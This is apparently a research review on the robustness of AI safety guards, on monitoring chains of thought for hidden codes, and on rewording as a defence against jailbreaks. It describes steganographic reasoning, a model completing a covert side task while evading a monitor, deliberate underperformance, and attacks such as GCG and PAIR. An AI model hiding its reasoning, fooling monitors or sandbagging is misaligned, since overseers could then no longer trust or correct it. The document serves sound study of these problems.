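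The trained guards were also tested on four styles missing from their training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. Flips among clearly unsafe answers fell for all six guards. Among clearly safe answers, flips rose for three guards: from 6 to 10 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13 to 17 per cent for Llama Guard 3 1B and from 19 to 27 per cent for Granite Guardian 8B. Scores can also move closer together but stay on opposite sides of the threshold. Llama Guard 3 8B originally gave a statement against flying the Mexican flag a score of 0.21 and its pirate version 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44.

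### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Consistency training provides no information about which label is right. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used labelled data to examine one shortcut, judging requests by how bluntly they are worded. The experiment compared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, with thresholds that allowed 1 per cent false alarms on ordinary chatbot prompts. All four text guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 per cent of the indirect versions and 94 per cent of the blunt ones, while the guard whose rate changed least went from 59 to 76 per cent.

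When a chatbot refused the blunt version of a request and answered a softer one, graders found at least one harmful answer to 86 per cent of these requests, which suggests that the indirect requests were not simply milder. Karne also changed the activations of one guard, Qwen3Guard, without changing the text. Adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect wording raised the guard's flag rate from 26 to 100 per cent on indirect requests that the chatbot had answered. The same difference, calculated from harmless requests only, raised it to 96 per cent. In this guard, then, bluntness counts as evidence of harm even when it comes from harmless text.

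Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of examples. The table gives results for prompts left out of training, with the threshold again set so that 1 per cent of ordinary prompts raise false alarms.

| Training examples | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
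| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% |

In the third row, indirect wording appeared only in harmful examples, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples with the same range of wording removed most of the resulting false alarms. Adding hard negatives from another benchmark, which were all indirect and safe, caused the opposite problem and eliminated the guard's gains on 24 outside benchmarks.

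### Flips without any rewording

A guard can also change its verdict when the text it is judging stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, as a search-based chatbot might. Verdicts on the requests flipped in 10.9 per cent of cases on average, and 72 per cent of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Verdicts on chatbot answers flipped in 8.4 per cent of cases. A single passage caused most of the effect, so the amount of added text is unlikely to be the main cause.

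Framing can also change a classifier's verdict. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that one kind of framing around unchanged replies moved 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts from unsafe to safe and only one from safe to unsafe. Adding a moralizing sentence at the end moved 16 from safe to unsafe and none the other way. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that length alone can flip the labels of some small guards.

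### When an unfamiliar script means "unsafe"

An early multilingual version of HaloGuard relied on a shortcut like Karne's. Only the harmful half of its training data had been translated, so non-Latin scripts appeared mostly in harmful examples. As a result, the guard gave near-certain "unsafe" scores to harmless sentences such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

For the July 2026 release, the team wrote harmful prompts and harmless counterparts on the same topics with similar vocabulary, and translated both from English into 46 other languages. An English keyword filter had missed a translation model's refusal in Swahili, so the refusal entered the data as a harmless prompt. In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked whether translations kept the harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks and a manual review found accurate. The team switched this check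 off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so three of the languages with the least training text also had fewer safeguards against bad translations.

The table gives error rates for the two released sizes, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

| Language | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
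| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* labels the last two rows "Southeast Asian" and "Indic". But its overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public multilingual test, only if "Southeast Asian" means just Thai and "Indic" just Hindi. This table and the report's PolyGuardPrompts score are almost certainly the same evaluation, though the report presents them as two and treats their agreement as reassuring.

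On the same test, the English false-alarm rate is 22.1 per cent, so European languages do better than English, and Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic do about as well. The extra false alarms are concentrated in Hindi and Thai. The report concludes that every language group suffers from over-blocking because it compares these rates with an English figure of 4.3 per cent from seven other benchmarks. Missed harm does rise outside English, from 0.3 per cent to between 1.0 and 8.7 per cent for the smaller guard.

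Changing the threshold would not fix the Hindi results. If scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, the 0.8B guard's error rates imply that the average scores are 3.5 standard deviations apart in English and 1.1 in Hindi. A threshold that lowered the Hindi false-alarm rate to the English rate of 22.1 per cent would make the guard miss more than a third of harmful Hindi prompts.

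The cause of the pattern is unknown. Script alone can't explain it, because the guard handles Chinese, Korean and Arabic. The makers blame a small share of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian training data, but by their own figures those shares (28.7 and 30.1 per cent) are larger than the shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4 per cent) and for Arabic-script languages (27.7 per cent).

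### Thirteen languages for a hundred

CREST trains a guard without collecting data in every language. Bansal and Mishra translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, averaged a multilingual model's activations for each language and grouped the averages into eight clusters. They then trained the guard on 13 languages, with at least one from each cluster, and relied on the shared representation to transfer the training to the other languages.

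Transfer within a cluster worked well in their tests. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese itself. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + misses)

Averaged over six test sets, the larger CREST guard scored 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages it was not trained on. These scores are close, but the average hides false alarms. HarmBench and RedTeam2k contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flags everything would score 100 on them. It would score 66.7 on JBB-Behaviors, which contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

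| Language | HarmBench | RedTeam2k | JBB-Behaviors | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Javanese | 90.1 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 86.3 |
| Hausa | 88.6 | 87.6 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| Thai | 86.9 | 88.4 | 68.6 | 84.7 |

CREST scored higher in Thai than in English on RedTeam2k, but its Thai score on JBB-Behaviors was close to what a classifier would get by flagging everything. It therefore probably flags many more harmless requests in Thai than in English, as HaloGuard does, although poor translations could contribute. A guard can also achieve a low false-alarm rate by calling everything safe, so *BabelSafe* (2026) highlights low false-alarm rates only for guards that catch at least half of the harmful prompts.

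Machine-translated tests may also overstate the performance of a guard trained on machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which uses locally specific safety labels, the larger CREST guard scored 56.8, compared with 75.7 for PolyGuard-Qwen, an even larger guard trained on 17 languages.

The PolyGuard family is still competitive on ordinary multilingual prompts. On PolyGuardPrompts, its three models have F1 scores of 83.8, 86.0 and 87.1, compared with 86.1 and 88.0 for the two HaloGuards. But the larger HaloGuard's 88.0 includes a score of 67.0 in Hindi.

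### Paraphrase and translation on the same guard

Llama Guard 3 8B has been tested on both paraphrases and translations. At least one paraphrase flipped its label for 59 per cent of the answers it had classified as unsafe. In Bansal and Mishra's tests, its average F1 was 85.8 in English and between 82.8 and 84.1 in five western European languages. These results don't necessarily mean that translation affects the classifier less, because the flip rate counts the worst paraphrase in each set, whereas an F1 average can stay steady while individual verdicts flip in both directions.

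Only Demirkiran and Ernstberger make a direct comparison, using guards that judge an AI agent's actions. They applied every change to the same requests and counted individual verdicts. In the table, "rewording" is the average over five English paraphrases, and the placebo changes only spacing.

| Guard | Placebo | Typos | Rewording | French | Turkish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 11.9% |
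| AgentDoG 4B | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | 4.4% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.8% | – |

For the three small guards, typos changed few verdicts, while translation into Amharic changed about twice as many as rewording did. Translation into French changed roughly as many as an English paraphrase, even though it replaces almost every word. A guard's proficiency in the language seems to matter more than the number of tokens changed. The verdicts of Qwen 3.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed under any of the perturbations.

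Translation mainly added false alarms among open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters, while all the statistically significant increases in missed attacks came from guards with fewer than 10 billion. The largest increase was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks in Amharic. ShieldAgent's many flips helped, because it blocked fewer harmless actions in every language and still caught about as many attacks.

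These experiments translated only the user's request. *ToolRosetta* (2026) found that rewriting the action itself in a different notation can have a much larger effect. TS-Guard, which was trained on actions in one format, blocked 7.8 per cent of harmless actions in that format and 29 per cent when they were written as shell commands. StepGuard, a newer guard from the same group, was trained on contrasting actions in the same context, and its flip rate stayed within 1.1 points of its placebo rate.

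## What do paraphrase and translation reveal about monitoring a chain of thought?

A watermark or a guard model fails its test when rewording a text changes the result. With a chain of thought, rewording tests the text itself. If a model can no longer use its own reasoning after someone rewords it, some of what made the text useful was in its wording, and a monitor that reads for meaning would miss that part.

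Rewording a model's reasoning and measuring what happens to its answers is a better test for hidden information than reading the text for signs of a code. Odd phrases can be left over from training, and text that looks normal can carry hidden information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) includes a passage of strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's model o3 that could be harmless or encoded.

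### Measuring dependence on wording

Lanham and colleagues ran an influential early version of the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). On a few multiple-choice datasets, they reworded a model's reasoning, cut it short or replaced it with filler. These changes sometimes altered the final answer. The team found little sign that the benefit of reasoning came from its phrasing.

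Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the idea into a score called *paraphrasability*. They let a model reason and answer, then record the probability it gives that answer, p_orig. GPT-4o-mini rewords the reasoning, keeping its meaning and approximate length, and they record the probability of the same answer again, p_para. The score is

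paraphrasability = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

The score lies between −1 and 1. Zero means rewording made no difference, and a negative score means rewording made the answer less likely. The table shows the score for different falls in probability.

| Probability before rewording | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.21 |
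| 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | −0.82 |

A 0.05 fall in probability scores three times as badly when it starts from 0.90 as when it starts from 0.50, and the score becomes extremely sensitive near certainty. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 would almost never change the answer, but it scores nearly as badly as a fall from 0.90 to 0.10. A strongly negative score is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying probabilities, or at least the model's accuracy before and after.

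To check whether the score detects encoded reasoning, Liu and colleagues needed models known to use it. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples from each of three puzzle tasks, chosen because reasoning matters for them. A different small model solved 15 to 18 per cent of these puzzles without written reasoning and more than 90 per cent with it. One copy learned from ordinary reasoning and another from reasoning in a private code. A third learned to write about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer. The last copy received the answer in its prompt and learned to write reasoning that led up to it.

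The team also calculated two companion scores, one for removing the reasoning and one for replacing it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. Together, the three changes should distinguish the four models:

| What the model does | Reasoning removed | Reasoning reworded | Reasoning replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in ordinary language | Answer less likely | Little change | Answer less likely |
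| Reasons in a private code | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Answer less likely |
| Calculates internally while writing irrelevant text | Answer less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Justifies an answer it already has | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

As training went on, each score mostly separated its target model from the healthy one, but rewording had a small effect. Across two paraphrasers and two settings, the encoded model's average score ranged from −0.020 to −0.048. If a probability starts at 0.90, a score of −0.048 means it falls to about 0.89. The standard deviations, from 0.043 to 0.059, were larger than the averages. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, between a fifth and a third of the encoded chains would score above zero.

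With enough examples, a developer could still detect an average shift of that size during training, which is one of the uses Liu and colleagues propose. But the score is weak evidence about any single chain of thought. On one task, the signal also faded later in training, when the code should have been most firmly established. The encoded model's prompt contained the key to its code, so the experiment didn't involve a code that a model had developed for itself.

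### Does rewording distract the model?

A model could do worse with reworded reasoning just because the text no longer resembles its own writing. It could also detect the edit, infer that it is being tested, and change its behaviour.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that current open models notice when their reasoning has been changed. The team altered half of the chains of thought given to four large open models and warned the models of possible tampering. In most cases, the models did at best modestly better than guessing, even when the team had paraphrased all of the reasoning so far or replaced it with another model's. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. When the team told the models that one step had been paraphrased and asked which, every model identified it in only a low single-digit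 percentage of cases. The same models found an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases.

This makes deliberate reactions to rewording less of a worry, at least for these models. Outsiders can't insert edited reasoning into the strongest commercial models, so Napa and colleagues couldn't test them. A model can also do worse with edited text even if it can't report the edit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rewording moderately reduces performance in models not trained to handle it, for example because the paraphrase removes hedging words. Those words may prompt a model to check its work, so removing them could hurt performance even though they contain no hidden reasoning.

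### Training new models on reworded reasoning

Anthropic's test reduces this problem by giving a model the chance to learn the reworded style:

1. Collect correct reasoning from the finished model.
2. Ask another model to paraphrase it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. Train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

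If the original reasoning depends on its exact wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

Paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the model's system card, the two copies each solved about 86.4 per cent of mathematics problems on the first attempt, with a difference of about 0.2 percentage points. A copy trained with empty reasoning solved 16.3 per cent, so written reasoning raised the score by about 70 percentage points.

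That is good evidence that the model's mathematical reasoning doesn't rely on a fragile code in the choice of words. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of reasoning, because a code the model used only rarely, such as when sabotaging a task, would hardly affect an average over mathematics problems. Anwar and colleagues also raise the possibility that the two copies match because neither learned to use a code in the original text. They describe Anthropic as the only frontier developer to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning as of April 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a section on ruling out such content.

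### Can a paraphraser remove a code?

The distillation test assumes that the paraphraser removes any hidden signal and keeps everything else. Anwar and colleagues tested that assumption by planting signals. They trained a model to summarize loan applications and to decide from a summary whether to accept the applicant. The right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries never stated. A reader with only the financial facts could get about 70 per cent of decisions right.

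The team trained versions of the model with six codes for nationality. Two codes were in the formatting, two in the wording or grammar, and two in the content of the summary. Before the summaries were paraphrased, every version decided correctly 100 per cent of the time. The team then had a model paraphrase 1,000 summaries for each code with a mild prompt and a strong one. The mild prompt was adapted from the one in Anthropic's original test, and the strong prompt asked for changes to formatting, word choice and sentence structure.

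| Where the signal was | Correct after mild paraphrase | Correct after strong paraphrase | Meaning damaged by strong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Formatting, second code | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Wording, first code | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Wording, second code | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Content, first code | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Content, second code | 100% | 100% | 14% |

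Five of the six codes still worked well after the mild paraphrase, which kept 46 to 74 per cent of the original word pairs. In the strong paraphrase, 68 to 84 per cent of the word pairs were new, and the codes in formatting and wording became much weaker. But an AI judge found that the strong paraphrase also damaged the meaning of 12 to 24 per cent of summaries, compared with at most 6 per cent for the mild version. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error. The judge read only 100 summaries per code, so small differences in the last column mean little.

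The team paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code and confirmed that the damage mattered. After the strong paraphrase, a separate model's accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67 to 59 per cent, while its accuracy on those it should have accepted rose slightly. The vaguer wording had removed some of the reasons for rejection.

Neither paraphraser did much to disrupt the codes in the content, and a better one wouldn't either. If the choice of facts carries the signal, any faithful paraphrase or translation will preserve it, however much it changes the form.

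Both outcomes of the distillation test are therefore ambiguous. Equal performance could mean that there was no code or that it survived. A drop could mean that the paraphraser removed a code or damaged the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues conclude that this is a poor test for encoded reasoning, which seems too harsh for the Mythos Preview result. As they acknowledge, mathematics probably offers fewer ways to hide a signal in the content than a loan summary does. They also deliberately trained their models to use codes, and a code that arose by accident during reinforcement learning might be messier and easier to disrupt. The near-identical scores are still evidence against such a code, though they can't rule out one that survives paraphrasing.

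### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose leaving the text alone and comparing how much it helps two readers. One is the model that wrote it. The other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. The team measures how much the reasoning raises each reader's accuracy on a chosen question:

- I_model = the model's accuracy with the reasoning, minus its accuracy without it
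- I_trusted = the trusted reader's accuracy with the reasoning, minus its accuracy without it

The *steganographic gap* is I_model − I_trusted. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) Dividing by I_model gives a normalized gap:

normalized gap = 1 − I_trusted / I_model

Suppose the reasoning raises the model's accuracy from 40 to 90 per cent and the trusted reader's from 40 to 60 per cent. The gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points and the normalized gap is 30 / 50 = 0.6, so the trusted reader misses three fifths of the benefit.

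The measure gave sensible results in controlled tests. The normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the team enciphered a larger share of the words in the trusted reader's copy. In a coin-tracking task, the team trained one model to reason with a private vocabulary and gave its reasoning to a model that had never learned that vocabulary. The normalized gap was 0.92, compared with about zero when both readers had the same training.

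The gap was also positive for all six loan codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points. But a gap of around 30 points was almost guaranteed, because the trained model was right every time by design and a reader without the code could reach only about 70 per cent. One of the largest gaps arose partly because the trusted reader wasn't used to the style of the summaries. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent when the team asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style first.

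The gap also depends on the reader in less obvious ways. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and found that readers based on the newer GPT-5 models decoded less of it than readers based on GPT-4.1. Being from the same model family may have helped the GPT-4.1 readers. In the coin task, letting a reader reason for longer also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the vocabulary. A large gap is therefore better evidence of a code if it persists across several capable readers.

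The result can depend heavily on the choice of question. In one test, the cipher left numbers unchanged, so the trusted reader could still use them to solve the mathematics problems, and the gap for that question was close to zero. But the reader could no longer find remarks showing that the model knew it was being evaluated, and the gap for that question rose sharply. An auditor who checked only mathematical answers would have concluded that the reasoning was legible.

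A zero gap doesn't mean the reasoning is harmless, either. Anwar and colleagues trained a model whose loan summaries revealed the biased decision through their tone. An untrained model could read the tone just as well, with both reaching about 88 per cent accuracy, so the gap was correctly measured as zero even though the bias remained. A model could also deliberately underperform on the test to make its advantage look smaller, although it would have to guess how well the trusted reader was doing.

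The team also used the gap to train a better paraphraser. They rewarded it for making the coin-task reasoning useful to the trusted reader without changing the original model's answers, and the gap nearly disappeared. An ordinary paraphraser that preserved the answers did not have this effect. The trained paraphraser worked mainly by translating the private vocabulary into words the reader could use, which exposed the information rather than removing it.

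### Rewording every step

Paraphrasing a chain of thought once, after the model has finished it, leaves a loophole because the model could work through several hidden steps and then state the result plainly. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the paraphrase would destroy the hidden steps but keep their result.

Liu and colleagues' score has this weakness because it uses finished chains, whose last lines usually state the answer. The model can copy a plainly stated answer from the reworded chain even if it can no longer follow the steps. Anthropic's distillation test is less vulnerable to it because the model trained on paraphrases has to produce the whole chain itself for each new problem.

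In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues considered a stricter standard called *paraphrase invariance*. After every step, or every few steps, a paraphraser would reword all the reasoning so far, and the model would continue from the new version. The paraphraser could also replace details that have no clear meaning or source in the context. If the model behaved much as before and solved as many problems, its reasoning probably wouldn't depend on anything people couldn't understand.

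The argument for the standard is that it tests each step before the model can build on it. But it would still miss a model that used encoded reasoning very rarely, and the result depends on the paraphraser. A weak paraphraser might miss hidden content, and a strong one could itself be misaligned and help preserve it. Constant rewording also takes more compute, because the model has to process the changed text again instead of reusing its stored calculations.

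Sheffield and colleagues think companies should measure whether a model is invariant to paraphrase, but they don't make invariance a requirement. Nobody can know before training whether a model will be invariant, and today's models may not meet a strong version of the standard. Their main proposal is a measure of how much calculation a model's design allows between points where it must write readable text, which a developer can work out before training. They cite the Mythos Preview test as evidence that current models can withstand some rewording after suitable training, but note that this test differed from rewording each step.

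### Reasoning in another language

Translation changes more of the wording than even a strong paraphrase, so it seems like a natural next test. Its main difficulty is that a model may lose accuracy because it reads the new language badly. Translating the reasoning into Swahili, for example, could make it useless to the model without removing any hidden code.

The best evidence concerns reasoning that models write in other languages from the start. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They started each chain with a phrase in the language of the problem, which reliably kept the reasoning in that language. They then cut the reasoning off at points ranging from no reasoning to the full chain and asked for an immediate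 answer.

The table gives results for the largest model. The second column is its average accuracy over all the cut-off points. The third counts only correct answers that the model gave before the answer appeared in the visible reasoning. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Language | Average accuracy | Correct before the answer appeared | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
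| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |

In every language, the model often reached the answer before writing it down. In languages such as English, French and Chinese, it solved around a fifth of the problems without any written reasoning. A monitor that reads the early steps may therefore see a calculation the model has already finished internally.

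Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that this internal reasoning is weaker in low-resource languages, where the model relies more on written steps. The last column complicates that conclusion, because when the model was right in Swahili, it was at least as likely as in English to be right before the answer appeared. Its lower Swahili score in the third column could simply reflect that it solves fewer Swahili problems overall. Testing whether written steps matter more in Swahili would require comparing each partial accuracy with the accuracy for the full chain.

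The model's internal predictions also developed similarly across languages, broadly following the English pattern. This suggests that the model does much the same calculation whether it writes its reasoning in French, Thai or English. It doesn't show that the written reasoning describes that calculation accurately in any language.

None of the experiments described here translated a finished chain of thought and had the model continue from the translation. Such a test would need to control for how well the model reads the target language. Researchers could translate both the model's own reasoning and a clear human-written solution to the same problem, then give each translation to the model. If both became less useful, the likely cause would be the translation or the model's grasp of the language. If the model's own reasoning lost much more of its usefulness than the human solution, that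 would be better evidence that the reasoning depends on its original wording.

The steganographic gap could help if the trusted reader knows the language well. Anwar and colleagues observe that a French text has no usable information for readers who understand only English. A monitor with poor Swahili would therefore produce a large gap even on honest Swahili reasoning. That gap would still be a problem for oversight, because the monitor couldn't follow the text, but the fix would be a monitor with better Swahili.

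These studies also leave open whether a monitor reads translated reasoning as well as the original. The closest evidence comes from judges and guards that read other kinds of text. The AI judge in the government-run tests was less reliable in some languages than in others, while the strongest agent guards hardly changed their verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request. Reasoning about a covert plan is longer and less explicit than most requests, so good results on requests may not carry over. A direct test would give a monitor the same chains in several languages, some with signs of misconduct and some without, and count missed cases and false alarms.

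### Reasoning that never appears in the text

A chain of thought can be legible and still leave out what a monitor needs. Anthropic tested this by giving models a long, ordinary job along with a harmful side task and telling them to complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When the monitor could read the reasoning, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in roughly 4 to 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

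The monitor caught the two older models because, with plenty of time to think, they mentioned the side task in their reasoning on nearly every attempt. Mythos Preview's reasoning covered only the main task, so a paraphrase or translation of it wouldn't mention the side task either. Reading the reasoning still helped the monitor, since *Section 4b* gives an unnoticed success rate of 13.8 per cent when the monitor couldn't see it.

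A separate audit of Mythos Preview also found signs of unwritten thoughts. It used a tool that describes a model's activations in English. In 6.5 per cent of turns, these descriptions suggested that the model recognized a test, although its text gave no sign of it. The model showed such awareness in its text in only 1.1 per cent of turns. Anthropic warns that the tool can make up details, so the first figure is less certain than the second.

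Harder tasks offer some protection if a model can't solve them without writing out the steps. On competition mathematics, the models that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested rarely found the answer early. But these were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and newer systems may need less visible reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its own tests, found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, for reasons that remain unclear.

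Rewording tests can't detect reasoning that a model carries out without writing it down. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 both with and without its written reasoning, paraphrasing that reasoning will usually leave the probability near 0.90. Its paraphrasability score will then be close to zero, as it would be for a model that writes out every step in plain language.

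## Can rewording or translating text serve as a defence?

Rewording defends a model well against attacks that depend on exact wording, but does little against a request that is harmful however someone phrases it. Rewording or translating a text destroys anything that depended on its exact form, including an attacker's carefully chosen string of characters, but mostly preserves its meaning. This is also why translation is so damaging to watermarks. Operators can reword prompts before they reach a model, translate messages before a classifier screens them, or rewrite training data to remove hidden signals.

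### Breaking an exact string

Early defences of this kind targeted GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that adds about 20 tokens of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. An automated search finds tokens that make the model comply, which can take hundreds of thousands of model queries. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. The table shows how often the harmful requests succeeded with and without the added tokens.

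| Model | Attack | Attack, then paraphrase | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It barely helped Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests without any attack. Alpaca's harmful answers dropped slightly because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes apologized instead of rewording a harmful prompt.

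Jain and colleagues also tried *retokenising*, which keeps every character but randomly splits the text into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The attack's success rate fell to 52 per cent on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but rose from 70 to 78 per cent on a third model, Falcon. Retokenising also made Vicuna answer more harmful requests with no attack added, 11 per cent instead of 6, probably because its refusals depended partly on familiar tokens.

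*SmoothLLM*, a defence that Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, introduced, uses random edits instead of a paraphraser:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change a random share of the characters in each copy, such as 10 per cent.
3. Let the model answer every copy.
4. Check whether more than half of the answers are harmful, and return one that agrees with the majority.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1 per cent when it used more than six copies of the prompt with randomly replaced characters. It also halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of PAIR, which uses a second model to write fluent jailbreaks. This was early evidence that random edits could help against fluent jailbreaks as well as nonsense strings.

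### Why voting works on strings but not on meaning

If each edited copy gets a harmful answer with probability p, the probability that the vote returns a harmful answer is

P = Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t greater than N/2

Suppose an attack works only if 20 particular characters stay intact, and each character has a 10 per cent chance of changing. The attack survives in a perturbed copy with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A reader can still understand a harmful request in fluent English after a few typos, so its chance of succeeding in a perturbed copy is roughly the rate at which the model would answer the unchanged request.

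| Prompt | Harmful answer to one copy | Harmful answer after a vote of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that needs 20 exact characters | 12% | 0.04% |
| Fluent request the model often refuses | 40% | 17% |
| Fluent request the model often answers | 60% | 63% |
| Fluent request the model nearly always answers | 90% | 99.8% |

Voting amplifies whatever the model does most of the time, so it helps when the edits push p well below half and can hurt when they push it above half. If typos disrupt the tokens that usually trigger a refusal and raise p from 40 to 60 per cent, the vote returns a harmful answer 63 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent.

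A stricter system could refuse a request whenever the model refuses any of the ten copies. This would block the request in the last row 65 per cent of the time, but it would also block a harmless request 40 per cent of the time if each copy had a 5 per cent chance of refusal.

SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate falls gradually instead. In one of their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2, the attack still worked about 10 per cent of the time after ten changes, and the rate levelled off near 4 per cent. They propose a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimate ε from tests. Neither version of the guarantee offers useful protection if the harm is in the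 meaning of the whole prompt, because a few edits can't reliably remove it.

### What stronger tests found

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested defences on ordinary-sounding questions. They had a model without safety training write harmful answers to a request, then asked GPT-4o for questions that would lead to those answers. The table shows attack success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

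| Attack | No defence | Non-dictionary words removed | Synonyms substituted | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search for a string | 93% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| PAIR | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| GCG | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| Natural questions | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk about this work, Addepalli (2025) said the success rate was "not falling at all" under such defences. It fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, and the effect on any single question may have been much larger, because the attack succeeds if any of about 1,000 questions works. In a related test on the same model, an average of 123 questions worked, so a defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would still leave about 12. The result is bad news for defending against a persistent attacker, but it doesn't show that random edits have no effect on a typical question.

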